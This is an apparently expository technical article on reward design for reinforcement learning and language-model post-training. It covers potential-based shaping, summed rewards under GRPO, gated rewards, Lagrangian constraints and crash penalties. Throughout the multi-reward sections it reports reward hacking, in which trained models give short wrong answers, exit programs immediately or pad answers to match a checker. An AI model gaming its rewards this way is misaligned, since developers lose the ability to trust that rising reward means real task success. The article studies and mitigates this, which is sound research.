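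Potentials that depend only on the state can also change during training without breaking the guarantee. As Bahrpeyma reports, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that the bonuses still cancel if each has the form $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s)$, with suitable bounds and a fixed potential at the end of an episode. The agent must lose the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. Suppose the software adds a potential of 10 when the robot enters the lift but subtracts only 4 when it leaves. Ignoring discounting, each visit then adds 6 to the robot's reward, so it can gain reward by entering and leaving repeatedly, as in the bicycle problem.

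This mismatch can easily arise in algorithms that store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. If the software updates the potential of the state the agent arrived in, but not that of the state it left, the guarantee no longer applies. Bahrpeyma discusses two approaches that treat both states consistently. Storing the original bonuses preserves the cancellation, but the agent learns from a mixture of bonuses based on many different potentials. Recalculating the potentials of both states with the latest potential function gives a valid bonus at that moment, but the learning target shifts with every update. Bahrpeyma's review found no controlled study of which approach works better.

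### When the guarantee holds but learning fails

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, and details that don't matter in the theorem can affect what the network learns. For example, adding a constant to every potential shifts the return of every policy equally in a task that never ends. But according to Bahrpeyma, Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko found in 2025 that this shift measurably changes how well shaping works in deep reinforcement learning. Rescaling the combined reward during training, a common technique, can also change the size of the bonus relative to the task reward.

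Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, provide stronger evidence that preserving the best policy is not enough. They used *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent seldom finds any reward unless it explores systematically. A standard remedy is a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, but this can change the best policy. The researchers compared the plain bonus with three methods designed to keep its benefits without changing the best policy, and none of the three scored higher.

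Each method had a different problem. One adds the bonus during an episode and subtracts the total on the last step, scaled up to undo the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,001-step episode becomes a penalty of about 23,000 at the end. Agents trained this way never scored, though there was only one run of each version. A more general method, which the researchers set to subtract each bonus one step later, did better but scored significantly below the plain bonus. They also adapted Behboudian and colleagues' approach by fading the bonus out over the first half of training. The agent did well at first, then got worse as the bonus approached zero, and didn't recover.

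Forbes and colleagues propose a method that changes the bonus only when it would reverse the choice between a good action and a worse one. If the agent estimates that an action is worse for the game's score but the bonus makes it look better, the method cuts the bonus just enough to prevent the reversal. It can also raise the bonus for a good action. The resulting bonus can depend on the agent's actions in ways that no potential-based bonus can. This doesn't contradict the converse of Ng and colleagues' theorem, because the method relies on estimates of value in the particular environment.

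A version that phased in this correction during training beat the plain bonus over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game, and the researchers made several such comparisons. The proof that the method preserves the best policy also assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. The researchers phased the correction in because the value estimates are least accurate early in training.

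### A flawed reward stays flawed

Applying the theorem correctly preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, so if that reward is a poor proxy, its flaws remain. Whatever potential the company added, a robot trained to save minutes would still do best by brushing past everybody, and one whose proxy already gave too much reward for sitting in the lift would still do best by sitting there.

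Bahrpeyma argues that potential-based shaping assumes a known and correct task reward, but a reward model in RLHF is not guaranteed to provide one. Adding a potential-based bonus can still leave the best policy under the learned reward unchanged, but this does not help if that policy exploits the reward model's errors.

Potential-based shaping is safe because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but for the same reason it can't correct a bad objective. To stop the robot from brushing past people, the company needs a term that changes the best policy, and the size of that term matters again.

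## What goes wrong when several useful rewards are summed?

Developers of language models often add several rewards together. A maths model might earn one point for a correct answer, another for using the required format and a third for staying within a length limit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists length, format, style, grammar and readability as common secondary rewards, and warns that each extra component gives the policy something new to exploit. The sum can fail as a proxy even when each reward in it measures something the developers want.

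### How GRPO turns a sum into updates

Many of these training runs use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the model writes a group of $n$ responses, and the algorithm compares the reward $r_i$ of each response with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average and $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

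Suppose a model writes four responses to a maths problem and earns one point for being correct and one for being brief. The first response is correct but long, the second is short but wrong, and the other two are long and wrong. The sums are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so GRPO assigns advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1 and reinforces the short wrong answer as much as the correct one. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *profile aliasing*, because different combinations of rewards have the same sum. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that this happens with any two combinations that have the same weighted sum.

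Dividing by the standard deviation discards more information. *GDPO* (2026) points out that a pair of responses with total rewards of 0 and 2 gets the same advantages as a pair with 0 and 1. A response that meets both goals may therefore get no more credit than one that meets a single goal.

### A rising reward and falling accuracy

Yuan and colleagues trained models on maths problems with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. The format reward was 1 if the response consisted of a reasoning section followed by an answer section. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) and fell to 0 at 3,000, the maximum response length.

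Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards, for format and length, must therefore have risen from a combined 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and the typical response was soon correctly formatted but wrong.

The length reward didn't favour very short answers, since 2,800 tokens earned as much as ten. But a long attempt can run out of room before the answer section, and then it loses the format and length points as well as the correctness point. If an attempt at a hard problem earns all three points with probability $p$ and otherwise runs out of room and earns nothing, its expected reward is $3p$. A short guess in the right format earns 2 points even when it is wrong, so the long attempt has a higher expected reward only if $p$ is above 2/3.

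On easier problems, a correct answer within the limits earns a summed reward of 3, more than a short guess earns. The model can still get stuck on guessing, because once guesses dominate, few groups contain a correct response for GRPO to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this *shortcut lock-in*.

### Weights that adapt during training

Their remedy is to adjust the weights as training proceeds. For each reward $i$, the method keeps a running average $\mu_i$, a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. It then computes a priority $U_i$ and a weight $w_i$:

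$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar{\mu} - \mu_i)\big)\Big(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\Big)\,\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of rewards, $\bar{\mu}$ is the mean of their running averages, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and softplus is $\log(1+e^x)$, which is positive and rises with $x$. One factor is large when a reward lags behind the others, another when it varies a lot, and the third when it has stopped improving.

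For example, suppose the running averages are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 each for format and length, about where the run stood at step 40. If every reward is either 0 or 1 and the averages haven't changed recently, the default settings give weights of 2.87 for accuracy and 0.07 for each of the others. A short wrong answer in the right format then earns 0.13 instead of 2.

Yuan and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive weights on three sets of maths problems, MATH-500, AMC and AIME. The table gives average scores out of 100.

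| Model and weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| Fixed equal weights | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Adaptive weights | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

Training with fixed weights made the Qwen model less accurate. Adaptive weights reversed this, but the format and length scores were about 24 and 25 points lower than with fixed weights. The equal average of the three scores is higher with fixed weights, so adaptive weights are better only if accuracy matters more than format and length. Equal weights don't express that prior knowledge. For the DeepSeek model, adaptive weights hardly lowered the format and length scores.

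The researchers also encoded that knowledge directly, using fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. The Qwen model's accuracy rose only to 45.9%. The aliasing remains with these weights, because a correct answer that fails on format and length earns 1.5, the same as a wrong answer that satisfies both. Using the same preference throughout adaptive training gave 60.2% accuracy, about the same as adaptive training without it.

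These results come from single runs, and the AIME test has only 30 different problems. The default settings were the most accurate of those tried, though every other setting also beat fixed weights, with at least 54.5% accuracy. The benefit depended on the task. On questions that required cited sources, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. In open-ended conversation, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence tend to rise together, overall scores improved by only about half a point.

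Adaptive weighting gives a lagging reward more weight whether or not it deserves it. If a developer accidentally includes a reward that no good response can earn, its average stays low, so the method pushes the model towards it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't check the rewards themselves.

### When the easy reward wins from any starting point

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a case where the wrong behaviour scores higher on the summed reward, so better exploration wouldn't help. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary one, such as brevity, each of which is either 0 or 1. The policy chooses between an easy action, an intended action and one that earns nothing.

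The easy action always earns the auxiliary reward and earns the primary one with probability $\eta$. The intended action earns both with probability $\eta$. Otherwise, it earns the primary reward alone with probability $\rho$ and nothing the rest of the time. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the outcomes have these probabilities:

| Action | Both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
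| Easy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Intended | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 |

The sum gives the easy action 2 × 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.10 and the intended action 2 × 0.10 + 0.81 = 1.01. If the true reward has a weight of 0.9 on the primary reward and 0.1 on the auxiliary one, the easy action is worth 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.19 and the intended action 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.829. The sum ranks the easy action higher because that action is more reliable, although its true reward is less than a quarter of the intended action's.

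Li and colleagues prove that GRPO always ends up choosing the easy action under any *symmetric* rule, one where swapping the two rewards leaves the total unchanged. The rule must also give a higher total for one reward than for none, and never lower the total when a response earns an additional reward. Both $\eta$ and $\rho$ must be below 1. The result holds from any starting policy, even one that nearly always chooses the intended action.

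To see why, suppose both actions earn the double reward on the same 10% of occasions. On the other occasions, the easy action always earns one point, while the intended action earns one only 90% of the time. A response's advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the easy action has the higher average advantage whatever the rest of the group earns. The proof shows that this difference eventually outweighs any head start the intended action has.

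The true reward can rise before it falls. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05 for the easy action and 0.45 for the intended one, the intended action becomes more likely at first because the policy tries it more often. The easy action then becomes dominant, and the true reward falls towards 0.19. Two rewards that are each accurate can therefore produce a Goodhart effect.

The theorem models a much simpler process than real training. It covers one prompt and three actions, replaces random updates with their average, and omits GRPO's usual limits on how far the policy can move. It also describes only the eventual outcome, which can take many updates to reach. In the example, the easy action takes 10,235 updates to reach a probability of 99%, and in another case it takes a million. If $\rho$ is exactly 1, the two actions tie, and the one that starts with the higher probability prevails.

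### Why a smaller weight may not help

One fix is to give the auxiliary reward a smaller weight $w$. The easy action then earns $0.1 + w$ on average and the intended action earns $0.91 + 0.1w$, so the intended action is better when $w$ is below 0.9. In general, the threshold is $\rho$, so a prompt that the model rarely solves needs a much smaller weight.

GRPO makes this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that all eight attempts in a group are wrong. If two of those eight wrong answers are short, they get a reward of $w$ and the other six get 0. After rescaling, the short answers have an advantage of 1.73 whether $w$ is 1 or 0.001. In Li and colleagues' calculations with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0$, even a weight of 0.001 led to the easy action. Dr.GRPO, a version that doesn't divide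 by the standard deviation, avoids this problem but still needs a weight below $\rho$ for every prompt.

### Paying the second reward only when the first is earned

Li and colleagues propose a gate, which pays for brevity only when the answer is correct:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = R_P\,\frac{1 + \lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

$R_P$ is the primary reward, $R_A$ is the auxiliary reward, and $\lambda > 0$ is the weight of the bonus. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length.

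In the example, the easy action now earns 0.10, and the intended action earns $0.10 + 0.81/(1+\lambda)$, which is larger for any positive $\lambda$. It is 0.505 with $\lambda = 1$ and still 0.108 with $\lambda = 100$. A second theorem shows that GRPO converges to the intended action from any starting policy if $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1. Rescaling can't undo the gate, because a wrong short answer has the lowest possible reward and its advantage can therefore never be positive.

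The weight stops mattering only because both actions in the model are equally likely to get the double reward. If long solutions are instead correct 70% of the time and short ones 40% of the time, the expected reward under the gate is $0.7/(1+\lambda)$ for long solutions and 0.4 for short ones. Short solutions therefore score higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75. Accuracy then falls from 70% to 40%, even though the gate gives no reward for wrong answers.

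### How the rules performed in training

The researchers tested these ideas on open Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 billion to 30 billion parameters. In maths, the auxiliary reward was given for answers under 200 tokens or, in a deliberately flawed version, for negative final answers, which are correct on about 5% of problems. In programming, it was given for programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds or under 3 milliseconds. No correct program could meet the 3-millisecond limit, so the easiest way to earn that reward was to exit immediately.

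The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on problems kept out of training. The scores are pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Reward used in training | Brief | Negative | Fast | Exits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
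| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | – | – |
| Pays only if both are earned | 0.219 | 0.051 | – | – |
| Constraint on auxiliary reward | 0.222 | 0.040 | – | – |
| Each reward normalised separately | 0.217 | 0.021 | 0.372 | 0.123 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

Adding the brevity reward to the correctness reward produced nine-token guesses. The sum scored 0.220, while the gate scored 0.581 with responses 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training. In this setting, the sum still beat the untrained model, which often reached the length limit before finishing, so the sum failed relative to correctness-only training, not relative to no training.

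Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 protected this model against the negative-answer reward, but the same weights reduced Qwen3-1.7B's score to 0.040. When the rewards were weighted equally, a light KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a penalty 100 times as strong prevented nearly all learning.

The rule that gives a reward only when an answer is both correct and short also gives nothing for a short wrong answer, but training with it collapsed. It gives nothing for a correct long answer either, so lucky guesses become the easiest way to get any reward. The gate approaches this rule as $\lambda$ grows. Li and colleagues tested the gate on Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.25 to 4 and found no collapse, but even at $\lambda = 1$, about 39% of responses were short and wrong, compared with 7% after training on correctness alone.

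The constrained run required the auxiliary behaviour in at least half of the responses. Once the model exceeded this target, the pressure for the auxiliary reward fell to zero within about twenty steps, but accuracy didn't recover. The run had no minimum for correctness, so it doesn't test the constraint a careful designer would probably choose.

Normalising each reward separately removes some aliasing but can favour the wrong response. Suppose six of eight responses are correct and long, one is short and wrong, and one is neither correct nor short. Because brevity is rare in this group, it gets a large normalised score, which gives the short wrong answer a total advantage of 0.91, while each correct answer gets 0.20. A plain sum would give all seven equal advantages. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, separate normalisation with fixed weights gave an accuracy of 52.5% instead of 37.5%,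 but the untrained model was still better.

The results for other models were less uniform. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sum with the negative-answer reward matched correctness-only training for most of the run, then fell from around 0.7 to 0.044, a drop that would not have appeared in a shorter experiment. On the two Llama models, every method that shortened answers lost accuracy. The gate's accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 for correctness alone on both models, and the constrained runs also stayed above 0.6.

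### Choosing which reward to trust

The gate needs a primary reward, which Li and colleagues call the *anchor*. To choose it, they train a separate copy of the same model on each reward alone for 300 steps and measure how far the policy has moved. The reward that moved it least becomes the anchor. They reason that exploiting a reward often involves behaviour that the original model almost never showed, such as answering every problem with the same number.

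They measure the movement as the per-token KL divergence of the new policy from the original, on text that the new policy writes. The direction matters because text from the original model would hardly ever contain the new behaviour. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness on the new policy's text, but 0.15 and 0.68 on the original model's text, where choosing the smaller divergence would have picked brevity. Measuring on the new policy's text picked correctness in every setting they tested.

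However, a small movement shows only that a reward suits what the model already does. For example, a reward for answering in English barely changes a model that almost always answers in English. That reward would win the election, although it has nothing to do with solving problems. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward. A developer who already knows that correctness comes first can skip the election and use that knowledge directly.

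### When a gate is not enough

A gate fails when the model can exploit its anchor, which here is the correctness check. Suppose a model finds a trick that always passes the check with a short response. The trick earns 1, the highest reward available, while the intended action in the example earns 0.505, so the gate reinforces the trick.

Primary rewards do have such flaws. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model trained to name the emotions in a recording. The accuracy reward didn't penalise extra words, so the model listed many emotions to increase its chance of a match. The researchers multiplied that reward by a length penalty, which corrected the primary reward itself. In *RLAR* (2026), three versions of Qwen3-8B trained on learned reward models scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because they put their answers in the format of a different test. Gating a brevity bonus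 on those reward models' scores wouldn't have corrected the format.

A gate also gives the model little to learn from when the primary reward is very rare. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a correct one. In the other groups, every response gets a reward of 0 and GRPO makes no update. The theorem still guarantees eventual success, but training may end long before then.

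*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a practitioner's account of training a search agent on a sum of five reward terms, including correctness, support from retrieved text and a penalty for searching. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the reward kept rising while the share of exactly correct answers fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the four terms other than correctness by $f/(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is a score from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct answer, and reports that the reward hacking stopped.

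Verma's gate opens partly for a partly correct answer, which gives the agent some guidance before it gets a whole answer right. He warns that the gate can still block nearly all learning if $f$ is almost always zero, and suggests first training on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Removing the other rewards isn't necessarily safer. When he trained on correctness alone, the agent searched too much and training collapsed by about step 600, while the ungated sum lasted longer. This evidence comes from one project, and Verma reports unresolved disagreements between some of its evaluations.

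Finally, the gate can be wrong when developers want a trade-off. If they value correctness and brevity equally, the true reward in the two-action example is half the sum, which is 0.55 for the easy action and 0.505 for the intended one. Only the sum then selects the better action. Even with weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the easy action is better when $\rho$ is below 1/9. A quick answer is then worth more than a long attempt at a nearly impossible problem, but the gate still selects the long attempt.

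## When does a constraint do better than a penalty?

When a designer subtracts a weighted cost from a reward, the weight sets an exchange rate between the two but doesn't set how much harm the agent will do. Suppose the delivery robot has two options on each trip. The risky one has a reward and a cost of 1, and the safe one has a reward and a cost of 0. The company accepts an expected cost of at most 0.3 per trip. If the robot takes the risky option with probability $p$, its expected reward and cost are both $p$.

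With a fixed penalty, the robot trains on $r - \lambda c$, which has an expected value of $(1-\lambda)p$. The best policy always takes the risk if $\lambda < 1$ and never takes it if $\lambda > 1$. At $\lambda = 1$, every $p$ gives the same expected value, so the penalty doesn't favour 0.3 over any other $p$. With a constraint, the company maximises $p$ subject to $p \le 0.3$, and the robot takes the risk on 30% of trips.

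Raising a penalty makes the best policy jump from one corner of the polytope to another, as with the bonus for using the lift. A limit adds new corners, including the one at $p = 0.3$.

### The multiplier as a price

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight on the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit. In the example, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = p - \lambda(p - 0.3), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

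For any policy within the limit, the second term of $L$ is zero or positive, so the largest value of $L$ is an upper bound on the best reward within the limit. That bound is $1 - 0.7\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is at most 1 and $0.3\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is larger. The lowest bound is 0.3, at $\lambda = 1$, which equals the constrained robot's reward. The difference between the lowest bound and the best constrained reward is the *duality gap*, which is zero here.

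*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided the agent can choose from a broad enough class of policies. It holds even though the problem is not convex in the policy, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out. In a finite MDP, reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, so the problem can be written as a linear program, and a linear program with a solution has no duality gap.

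A zero gap means that the two best values match, but training on the right multiplier may still produce the wrong policy, since at $\lambda = 1$ the robot could settle on any $p$. If the robot cannot randomise, the gap is 0.3, because its best reward within the limit is 0 but the lowest bound is still 0.3. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where a gap appears because the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and plans for the worst case. Without that uncertainty, the gap in the example is zero.

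Outside reinforcement learning, a duality gap is common in the non-convex problems of deep learning. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example in which $x$ is chosen between 0 and $\pi/2$ to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. If the limit is 0.6, the best choice has a sine of 0.6 and a cosine of 0.8. A penalty on the sine with a weight below 1, including the correct multiplier of 0.75, leads to $x = \pi/2$, where the sine is 1. A weight above 1 leads to $x = 0$, where the cosine is 1. Adjusting the multiplier during training found the right answer, but only with strong enough damping.

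The multiplier measures how much expected reward would rise if the limit allowed one more unit of expected cost. It depends on the alternatives, so a weight tuned in one environment can be wrong in another. In the earlier lobby example, a trip through the lobby earned 1 with an expected cost of 0.2, the detour earned 0.6, and the multiplier was 2. Suppose a second building has a better detour that earns 0.9, which makes the multiplier $0.1/0.2 = 0.5$. With a weight of 1, the robot goes through the lobby on every trip in the first building and on none in the second. A limit of 1 on total expected cost allows it to use the lobby on half the trips in both buildings.

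Ramirez and colleagues make a similar argument about deep learning. A penalty weight has no meaning by itself, while a limit is in the same units as the thing it limits and so transfers more easily. In one experiment that required at least half of a network's parameters to be zero, finding a suitable penalty weight took seven training runs, while a constrained method needed one. They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. A developer can present lowering a penalty weight as routine tuning, even if it lets a language model produce a few more unsafe responses, but raising a stated limit on those responses is a visible change.

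However, the company doesn't always want the same limit in every building. Using the lobby for half the trips startles one person on average in either building, but it adds 2 to the robot's return in the first and only 0.5 in the second. If the company would give up exactly 1 unit of return to avoid startling one person, the robot should always use the lobby in the first building and never in the second, and a penalty with a weight of 1 produces both policies. A constraint is better when the company knows how much harm is acceptable, and a penalty is better when it knows how much return it would give up to avoid the harm. Ramirez and colleagues likewise restrict their argument to non-negotiable requirements.

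### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Since the designer rarely knows the multiplier in advance, a Lagrangian method learns it alongside the policy. After measuring the policy's expected cost $J_c$, the method updates

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it has room to spare.

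Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the robot learns the best policy for the current weight before each update. It takes the risk on every trip for three rounds, while the weight rises to 0.35, 0.70 and then 1.05. The robot then stops taking the risk, the weight falls to 0.90, and the robot starts again. Over many rounds, the robot takes the risk on an average of 30% of trips, because otherwise the weight would keep drifting up or down. But a developer who stops training after any round gets a robot that either always takes the risk or never does.

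*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the guarantees of Lagrangian training for language models apply only to an average over training, and that developers can't average a large model's parameters to obtain the corresponding policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) instead looks for an update rule under which the final policy itself converges.

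Real training changes the policy gradually, which can shrink the swings but doesn't necessarily eliminate them. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the multiplier. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the limit and jumps to its maximum when the cost is above it. They replace the jump with a continuous increase that can start before the average cost reaches the limit. In 6 of 18 settings on HASARD, a benchmark where agents see through a first-person camera, their agent earned a higher average reward than the human baseline while staying within the cost budget.

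### Penalties that match a constraint

The penalty $\lambda c$ charges the robot for all its risk, including the 0.3 that the company accepts. The company can instead charge only for the excess and maximise

$$p - \rho\,\max(0,\; p - 0.3).$$

Below the limit, each unit of risk adds 1 to this objective. Above it, each unit adds $1 - \rho$, which is negative for any $\rho$ above 1. The best policy is therefore $p = 0.3$ whether $\rho$ is 2 or 20. This is an *exact penalty*, one that gives the same answer as the constraint at a finite $\rho$.

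The required size depends on the multiplier, which is 1 here. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (Ni, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof of this equivalence for penalised proximal policy optimization, a 2022 method, when the penalty exceeds the largest multiplier. But the designer doesn't know the multiplier, and it can change. If the risky option's reward rises to 3, the multiplier also rises to 3, and a penalty of 2 no longer enforces the limit. An exact penalty is therefore still additive, though the designer can leave a wide margin for such changes.

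The penalty's shape matters too. If the company squares the excess, the best policy is $p = 0.3 + 1/(2\rho)$. This is 0.35 when $\rho$ is 10 and 0.305 when $\rho$ is 100, but never exactly 0.3. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties typically become exact only as their weight grows without limit, and large weights can make training noisier and the resulting policy too cautious.

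*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) gives the agent a small incentive for staying below the limit as well as a penalty for exceeding it. With $x$ as the excess, the penalty is $x$ above the limit and $\alpha(e^{x/\alpha} - 1)$ below it. The paper states that this penalty recovers the constrained solution whenever its weight is at least as large as the multiplier, but that can't be true in general. With $\alpha = 1$ and a weight of 2, reducing the risk from the limit of 0.3 to 0 lowers the robot's reward by 0.3 but earns it an incentive of 0.52, so the best policy takes no risk. A smooth transition at the limit may still make training more stable, which is the method's purpose.

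The simple penalty on all cost also works when the acceptable risk is zero, because in the example any weight above 1 then gives exactly the right policy. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a general version for agents that must stay out of a set of failure states. Above a finite penalty, every optimal policy is safe wherever safety is possible and also solves the constrained problem. The threshold depends on the reward, the discount factor and the longest time between an irreversible mistake and the failure. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the failure comes 50 steps after the mistake, discounting reduces the penalty to about 0.5% of its size, so the designer must make it about 194 times as large as a penalty that applies immediately.

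Ni and colleagues give explicit bounds on the penalties for a task in which an agent tries to reach a goal, uses a resource such as fuel along the way, and ends the episode if it breaks a rule. If reaching the goal earns 100 and a safe trip uses at most 50 units of fuel, the fuel penalty should be below 2 per unit and the penalty for breaking the rule above 100. A safe trip then always earns more than giving up. The proof assumes no random disturbances and no extra reward for approaching the goal. The designer also needs to know the maximum fuel use, which the researchers estimate by first solving simpler versions of the task.

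These exactness results fail for a popular kind of training that pays the agent for keeping its choices random. This payment is called *entropy regularisation*, and its weight is the temperature $\alpha$. In the robot example with a penalty of $\lambda$ on the risky option, the best policy takes the risk with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{(\lambda - 1)/\alpha}}.$$

At temperature $\alpha = 1$, the chance of taking the risk is 1.8% with a penalty of 5 and 0.0045% with a penalty of 11. No finite penalty reduces it to zero. At $\alpha = 4$, the chance with a penalty of 5 rises to 27%.

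*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that under entropy regularisation, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained policy exactly, but a large enough one comes as close as the designer wants. Once the penalty exceeds a certain finite size, the policy's most likely action is the same as under the constraint. A developer can therefore train with randomness and then deploy a robot that always takes its most likely action.

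The randomness may also improve safety after deployment. In a grid with a cliff, squares beside the edge have fewer safe moves, so a safe policy can't be as random there. The agent therefore avoids those squares, which leaves a margin for error. In the researchers' simulations of a pendulum and a hopping robot, policies trained at higher temperatures coped better with disturbances to their actions. But too high a temperature can prevent the agent from doing its task, and the hopping robot sometimes learned to stand still.

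### The risk that a crash penalty accepts

Every crash penalty implies a risk tolerance, which a designer can calculate before training. Suppose a self-driving car's reward gives 10 for reaching the destination, −50 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the car crashes with probability $q$, driving has the same expected reward as staying parked when

$$10(1-q) - 50q = 0, \quad \text{or} \quad q = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

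Driving therefore scores higher than staying parked even if the car crashes on one trip in seven. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 55 kilometres. To lower that rate to one per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 100,000, or 10,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and examines the reward functions of 10 in detail. It compares crashing halfway to the destination with staying parked. According to Knox's slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, 7 of the 9 reward functions that allowed this comparison gave the crash a higher return. This usually happens because the car earns reward for progress or speed before it crashes.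 For example, a car that earns 1 on each of four steps and loses 1 for the crash finishes with 3, while the parked car has 0.

One of the seven is the reward from a 2017 paper on CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 for each unit of distance towards the goal but, as Knox lists it, deducts at most 0.000002 for collision damage. For the two rewards that did score staying parked higher, the researchers converted the break-even crash rate into kilometres per collision and compared it with the records of American drivers. One of these two rewards is for crossing junctions, and it gives 1 for success and −10 for a collision. Ignoring its small time penalty, it breaks even at one collision in 11 crossings.

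These figures measure how dangerous driving can be before the reward function scores it below not driving. They don't predict how often a trained car will crash, because even with a small crash penalty, the car gets more reward by avoiding a crash if it gives up little other reward to do so.

With a constraint, the designer can state the acceptable crash rate directly, but checking a very low rate is difficult. To be 95% confident that a car crashes less than once per 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need about 300,000 kilometres of driving without a crash. Training with a penalty doesn't require this measurement, but the designer would need the same test to know whether the penalty had worked.

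### Limits on reward models

Language-model developers use constraints to keep one learned score from outweighing another. Safe RLHF trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model on judgements of harmlessness. It then maximises the reward, with the usual KL penalty, subject to a limit on the average cost.

In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed constraining the reward itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method and a later version of it. The developer first trains a model on the reward model without a KL penalty and tracks a more trusted "gold" score. The reward at which the gold score peaks is the *proxy point*. The developer then trains a new model to reach this point and stay near its original policy.

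Suppose the gold score peaks when the reward model gives 6. While the average reward is below 6, the multiplier rises and training pushes the reward up. Above 6, the multiplier falls, and because it can go as low as −1, training can push the reward back down. With several reward models, each has its own target and multiplier, so one score can level off while the others keep improving, which would not be possible if the whole training run were stopped early.

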